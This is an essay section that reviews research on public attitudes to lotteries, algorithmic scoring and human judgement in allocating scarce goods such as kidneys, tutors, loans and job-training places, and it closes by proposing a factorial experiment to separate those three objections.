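People mind chance less when they distrust the person who would otherwise decide. In Keren and Teigen's last experiment, 81 people rated ways of deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. They gave a coin toss an average of 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient, and 5.5 when one of them was the doctor's distant relative. This supports Stone's view that a draw is valuable because it keeps bad reasons out of the decision.

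Participants had come to tolerate the coin flip, but on average they did not prefer it to a choice that looked like favouritism. They still gave about 6 out of 10 to a decision that handed the kidney to the doctor's own relative. They might have answered differently if they had been the other patient or that patient's family.

People may also welcome a draw that spares them responsibility. Keren and Teigen describe an earlier experiment by Beattie and colleagues, in which participants imagined managing an inheritance for two sisters who both wanted the same piano. 63% preferred to have somebody else toss a coin, and 29% preferred to decide for themselves. The stakes were lower than in allocating a kidney, and here the participants didn't have to toss the coin themselves.

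Eliaz and Rubinstein (2014), in *On the fairness of random procedures*, studied the details of draws more systematically. They asked 677 students from 58 countries, all of whom had taken or were taking game theory, to compare six pairs of procedures. The two procedures in each pair had essentially the same odds. The table lists the more popular procedure in each pair first.

| Decision | Procedures compared | First is fairer | Second is fairer | Equally fair |
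|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which twin gets their mother's kidney | The doctor tosses the coin, or the mother does | 31% | 10% | 58% |
| When to hold an exam | Everyone votes and one vote is drawn, or one student is drawn and decides | 52% | 5% | 43% |
| Which worker who failed a test to fire | Read all the results, then draw, or read them in random order and fire the first who failed | 40% | 6% | 54% |
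| Whether to fire an employee | Count the committee's votes privately, or open them one by one before the employee | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| Whom to hire from two candidates | Hire the one drawn, or the one not drawn | 14% | 2% | 84% |
| Who among 20 wins a prize | Draw one name, or draw until a name comes up twice | 23% | 21% | 56% |

The twins' case shows why it matters who tosses the coin, even when the odds don't change. Eliaz and Rubinstein asked what was fair from the mother's point of view, and suggested that a mother who tosses the coin herself will feel responsible for the child who loses. UPMC, the hospital group in Pittsburgh, gave a similar reason for keeping doctors out of its antibody lottery.

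The case of the failed test is closer to a draw among scored applicants. If four workers failed, each has a one in four chance of losing their job under either method. Yet 40% thought it fairer to read all the results before drawing. Eliaz and Rubinstein explain this by a preference for keeping people on an equal footing for as long as possible. That preference favours a city that scores all 100 applicants and then draws over one that reads applications in random order and stops when the places are full.

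Eliaz and Rubinstein classified 31% of respondents as consistently treating procedures with equal odds as equally fair, and 30% as consistently preferring the one that seemed intuitively fairer. Students of game theory have practice at spotting equivalent lotteries, so the general public may care more about how a lottery is run.

### Chance in disguise

A random procedure can also be more popular if it doesn't look like a lottery. Keren and Teigen give the example of the 1968 European football championship, in which Italy beat the Soviet Union in the semi-final by a coin toss. Officials later replaced the toss with penalty kicks. These involve some skill, but Keren and Teigen think luck largely decides them.

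Bouacida and Foucart (2025), in *Rituals of Reason*, tested this preference in two experiments. Participants chose between an open lottery and another procedure, equally unpredictable and with the same success rate, for giving a reward to half of them. According to *Data Analysis for the Paper*, 75% of participants in the first experiment and 78% in the second preferred rock, paper, scissors to a lottery. Fewer, 46% and 56%, preferred an arbitrary rule based on time to the lottery.

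Few people were indifferent, even though their odds were the same either way. People disliked the lottery most when the alternative resembled a contest of merit. Some of the appeal of rock, paper, scissors may be that players make their own moves, since Bouacida and Foucart also found that people liked having control. But the result suggests that people object less to unpredictability than to its open use in making decisions.

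The title comes from Elster, who wrote that "rather than accept the limits of reason, we prefer the rituals of reason". A score calculated to six decimal places could be such a ritual. When applicants' scores differ by less than the model's margin of error, their ranking is partly luck, but it looks like a judgement of merit. Applicants might prefer it to an openly random draw for that reason, but their preference wouldn't make the ranking more accurate.

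### After the draw

Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, had people play games for money, because asking people what they think of a draw doesn't show how they would treat its result. In games of this type, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing, so a player who refuses an unfair offer in protest gives up money.

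In one game, Bolton and colleagues added either an equal division or a fair lottery to the possible proposals. Players accepted and refused offers in similar patterns in both versions, so a fair lottery worked about as well as an equal division. In another game, a draw selected the offer, and players were more likely to accept an unequal offer if the draw was unbiased. Suppose a draw gives you $2 out of $20. You would be more likely to accept if the draw had been equally likely to give you $18 than if it had been biased against you.

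These games provide some of the best evidence that a fair draw makes a bad result easier to accept, because the players received the result and could refuse it. The evidence fits Broome's idea that an equal chance is a partial substitute for the good itself. It also suggests that a city should be able to prove that its draw was fair. But the sums are small, and players lose money by refusing an offer, so they have a reason to accept offers they resent. Also, nobody had told the players beforehand that one of them deserved more.

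Other evidence suggests that people's commitment to equal chances may not last after the draw. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. Each decision involved 20 lottery tickets for two poor Kenyan families, and the winning ticket gave the family holding it $10. A computer had already allocated ten tickets, and the participant divided the other ten.

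Suppose the computer gives all its tickets to family A. Most participants then give all of theirs to family B, so that each family has a 50% chance. They then learn that one of their own tickets has won, but not which one, and that they may divide their tickets again. Family B is certain to win if they change nothing. The most common pattern in the experiments was to equalize the families' overall chances at first, then to divide the participant's own tickets equally between the families after this news.

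That favours family A, although each step seems even-handed. Family A has a 50% chance of winning with the computer's tickets, plus half of the remaining 50%, which makes 75% in all. Among participants who first decided after the news, the share who equalized the overall chances was 34 percentage points lower than among those who decided before it, and the share who split their own tickets evenly was 35 points higher.

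Some of these people might have given in to a temptation they would rather have avoided. To find out, Andreoni and colleagues offered participants the chance to commit to their first decision. About 40% wanted to be bound by it and about 30% wanted to stay free to change it, but the people most inclined to switch were more likely to want that freedom. When participants had to plan ahead, many gave instructions to equalize the chances now and to split the tickets again if one of theirs won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common approach is a simple rule of treating people equally at every stage, even if their overall chances end up unequal.

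The economist Mark Machina had described the opposite attitude in a story. A mother has one treat and two children, so she tosses a coin, and Abby wins. Ben points out that his mother preferred a toss to giving Abby the treat, so she ought to toss again. She replies that he has had his chance. The experiments suggest that many people would find it hard to be as firm as the mother. An official who held a fair draw might therefore face demands for another out of sympathy for the losers, even from people who had approved of the first.

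Participants in the experiments redivided the tickets before they learned which one had won, and they were deciding about other people's money, so the results don't show that people would take a prize from a known winner. In a real draw for training places, the losers would usually complain after the city had published the winners' names. By then the winners might have given up other plans, and the D.C. Circuit refused to take visas away from people in that position.

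Many people seem to care about both the chances and the result. In *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Feldman and López Vargas (2023) found that most participants in their experiment tried to make things fair beforehand but also changed how much risk they took because they disliked unequal outcomes. The same person can therefore hold both views in the German lawyers' argument over whether to judge a draft by its odds or its burdens.

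## What people accept when a machine decides, by score or by chance

None of the surveys about kidneys, vaccines and coin tosses involved a machine ranking the candidates beforehand. If a city used a model to score applicants for job training and then held a draw, an applicant who lost might object to the use of a machine, to the use of chance, or to the city's admission that its scores couldn't determine who should get a place.

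Nobody seems to have tested how people react to the kind of draw Jain and colleagues propose, in which an AI's scores set the odds. Searches of the web, news sites and the research archive arXiv found no such experiment, but they did not cover PubMed, the main index of medical research. The searches did find two studies in which people compared chance, an algorithm and human judgement for the same cases.

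### Tutors for 15% of struggling students

Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, surveyed 4,378 current and former parents from a nationally representative American panel. They read about a school district that could afford tutors for only 15% of the students who had fallen behind. The district's analysts proposed a model that would use ten years of student records to predict who was likely to fail ninth grade, and the students at highest risk would get tutors. Each parent compared this plan with one of four methods the district might already be using.

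| Existing method | How it chose students | Parents who called the algorithm fairer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | Every student could win, but academic and financial need improved the odds | 81% |
| Fixed rule | Cut-offs for test scores and family income | 61% |
| Parents' requests | Parents asked for a tutor if their child needed one and they couldn't pay | About 55% |
| School counsellors | Counsellors used their judgement and knowledge of the students | About 55% |

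About 45% of parents thought the counsellors were fairer than the algorithm, and only 19% thought the lottery was fairer than the algorithm, though no parent compared the lottery directly with the counsellors. At least 80% of parents at every level of education and across the political spectrum preferred the algorithm to the lottery. Opinions about parents' requests were much more divided. Among parents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm fairer than requests, compared with only 40% of those who had not gone beyond high school.

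In their explanations, most of the parents who disliked the lottery thought it would waste tutors. One wrote that it "may miss a student that really needs it", and others pointed out that a tutor could go to someone who was doing fine. That was a fair criticism of this lottery, because every student in the district was eligible, but it would not apply to a draw among 21 applicants with nearly the same score. The parents also read nothing about the model's errors before they chose. Many of the 81% can't have been very sure of their answer, because the lottery group's average was 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant that the algorithm was definitely fairer.

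The parents then learned that the model had wrongly rated students who moved between districts as having little need, because it had no grades or test scores from their old schools. Many of these students came from poorer families, and none got a tutor. Across all four comparisons, 63% of parents had called the algorithm fairer, but only 43% wanted the district to use it after learning of the error. Among those who had first called it fairer, parents with no more than a high-school education were ten percentage points more likely than college graduates to turn against it. The students the model missed would have had some chance of getting a tutor in the lottery, but the combined figures don't show how many parents would then have chosen the lottery.

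### When two good models disagree

In the other study, *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined reactions to predictive multiplicity among 358 American adults recruited through a paid survey site. Each participant read about one of eight uses of AI, such as finding tumours on scans, choosing whom to audit for tax, putting employees on probation or upgrading airline passengers, and rated how fair it was to use the model. Participants then learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but gave different answers in some cases, and rated the first model again.

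On average the ratings hardly moved, though the researchers had expected them to fall. On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the model would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points, while their sense that using it was appropriate rose by 0.13. So learning that an equally good model would have decided differently did not trouble people much when the decisions were about somebody else. The researchers expect that ratings would fall if people learned that the models disagreed about their own case, as the 22nd applicant for the training programme might.

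Participants had much stronger views about what should happen when the models disagreed. Asked to choose between pairs of methods, they chose a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one, and a random decision in only 27.9% of the pairs that included that. Only automatically giving the person the bad outcome was about as unpopular as a random decision. Building a more complex model was fairly popular. Keeping the first model's answer was not, but participants still tended to prefer it to a random decision.

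That last preference is the clearest evidence that people dislike chance itself, because the machine is the same in both cases and participants already know that the two models disagree. Meyer and colleagues point out that the two methods are mathematically the same for someone whose case comes up only once, since that person can't predict the result of either. They suggest that people may see a fixed model as more predictable and accountable. Bouacida and Foucart's participants similarly preferred rock, paper, scissors to an open lottery with the same odds.

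However, the 27.9% figure probably understates support for drawing lots over scarce goods. It includes cases such as the tumour scans, where patients aren't competing for anything and nobody has a good reason to leave the answer to chance. Random decisions were 11 percentage points more popular for rewards than for punishments. Participants often suggested a random choice for airline upgrades, where the number of seats is fixed, before seeing any list of methods.

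The study's stories also made human experts look unusually reliable, because they described the models' accuracy as how often they agreed with experts. Real experts can be much less consistent, as the Finnish grant panels were. Expert review may also be too expensive. Meyer and colleagues cite an estimate that equally good models of one simple type disagree about 44% of the people in a well-known set of criminal records. The city could afford to have caseworkers read 21 files, but a national benefits agency might have to review hundreds of thousands.

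### Dividing money and dividing chances

People may still like the idea behind a weighted lottery, that those with stronger claims should get more and those with weaker claims should get something. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018), Saxena, Huang and colleagues asked 200 Americans how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the better rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, for example, a proportional split would give the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200.

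Participants rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal one for all four pairs of rates. They also rated it as fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate when the rates were 55% and 50%, or 70% and 40%. When the rates were much further apart, at 90% and 10% or 100% and 20%, ratings of those two options did not clearly differ. In a second study, 1,800 people also learned the applicants' race, and they rated the proportional split as fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate for every pair. If the rates are the chances of full repayment, the proportional split between the 70% and 40% applicants would bring back about $29,500 on average, compared with $35,000 from lending everything to the 70% applicant.

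But a training place can't be divided the way a loan can. A draw with the same proportions would give the applicants chances of about 64% and 36%. On average, each would receive the same amount as in the split, but one would end up with $50,000 and the other with nothing. If the stronger applicant won, the result would be the one participants rated as less fair than the split. If the weaker applicant won, all the money would go to the person less likely to repay it, an option so hard to defend that the researchers did not include it. Someone can therefore consistently support proportional shares and oppose proportional chances. Hooker, for example, divides the £600 estate between Jack and Jill but rejects weighted lotteries.

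Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that they adapted the rule behind the proportional split, which was written for choosing one person, to a good that can be divided. Their results are more informative about how people react to small differences. With rates of 55% and 50%, participants in the first study thought an equal split fairer than giving everything to the better applicant, but with 90% and 10% they thought the opposite. This fits Piller's view that the weaker claim matters most when the two are close. It also suggests that people wouldn't insist on strict ranking for applicants a few points apart, provided the good could be shared.

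### Objections to randomized experiments

People also seem to resist chance when researchers use it to find out which of two policies works better. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies of this in 2019, with 5,873 participants. According to the summary quoted in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, people often approved of giving everyone either of two untested policies, but disapproved of randomly assigning people to one or the other in an experiment.

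Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that the result came from a statistical mistake. If 30% of people object only to A and a different 30% object only to B, each policy looks fairly popular by itself, but 60% of people will object to an experiment that includes both, even if nobody minds experiments. When Dietvorst and colleagues corrected the analysis, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested, out of nine in the original paper.

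In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), Michelle Meyer and three others then tried to settle the dispute by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment. They found that some people object to the experiment even when they approve of both policies, although the first studies may have exaggerated how many.

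This is only indirect evidence about allocation lotteries, because an experimenter could usually give everybody the same policy, whereas the city can't give 25 places to 100 people. But in the 2019 studies, the objections persisted even when all the options, including A for everyone and B for everyone, treated people unequally and at random, so chance alone can't explain them. People may have disliked hearing that nobody knew which policy was better, or the idea of being experimented on.

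### How much of the objection is to the machine

Whether people object to a machine deciding seems to depend on the decision. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if their health care provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. That question was about one patient's care, not about who should get a scarce treatment. For the tutors, a small majority of parents thought an algorithm was fairer than the school's counsellors, and some praised it for having no feelings about the children. Johnson and Zhang cite earlier research showing that people often think automated hiring decisions are unfair because the software ignores qualities that are hard to quantify. Applicants for job training might make the same complaint.

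People seem less troubled by admitting a tie than by breaking it at random. Keren and Teigen's students were much readier to call the reasons for saving two patients equal than to toss a coin. AI systems may be worse than people at admitting a tie. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study, led by researchers at Penn State University, that compared chatbots' choices between kidney patients with the answers people had given in earlier studies. The chatbots showed little of people's indecision and expressed unwarranted confidence when there was no clear right answer. A city that used a language model to score applicants therefore couldn't rely on it to report which were too close to separate, and would have to measure the model's error itself.

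The evidence so far suggests that people object mainly to chance, but it comes from different countries and concerns different goods and questions. For example, the parents who preferred an algorithm to a lottery were choosing between a machine and no machine as well as between a ranking and a draw.

### An experiment to separate the three

A single experiment could separate the three objections by changing one thing at a time. Everyone in it would read about the same programme, with 25 places, 100 applicants and 21 people near the cut-off, but the researchers would vary three details at random:

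- **The machine:** either an AI model or a panel of caseworkers scores the applicants.
- **The chance:** the last six places go either to the highest scores among the 21 or to winners of a draw.
- **The admission:** participants either learn that the 21 scores are too close to rank reliably, or read nothing about errors.

These choices produce eight versions of the story. Comparing the four versions with a draw to the four without one would show how much people mind chance, and the other two effects could be measured the same way. All the versions with a draw would have to describe it in the same words, because Keren and Teigen found that "equal chance" was far more popular than a coin toss. A ninth version, in which caseworkers interview the 21 and pick six, would compare the draw with the method that Meyer and colleagues' participants liked best.

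The combinations would be as informative as the separate effects. Suppose these invented percentages of people called the decision fair:

| What participants learn | Highest scores win | Draw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about errors | 70% | 40% |
| The scores are too close to rank | 50% | 50% |

In this example, people dislike the draw only while they believe the ranking is accurate, so the city could win support for the draw by publishing the model's error. If the draw were also 30 points behind in the second row, more information about the model would not help.

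The researchers would need about 3,100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect from any one of the three changes, and about 12,500 to detect one change altering the effect of another by five points. A survey could recruit that many people, but they would be judging somebody else's loss, and New Zealand's grant applicants showed how much opinions can depend on one's own result.

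The researchers could instead offer real places on a paid course and record whether the losers appealed, applied again or gave up a small payment to have a different rule next time. That would test acceptance much better, but it would be a much larger project. Only 15 of every 100 applicants would be borderline losers, so finding 3,100 of them would take more than 20,000 applicants.
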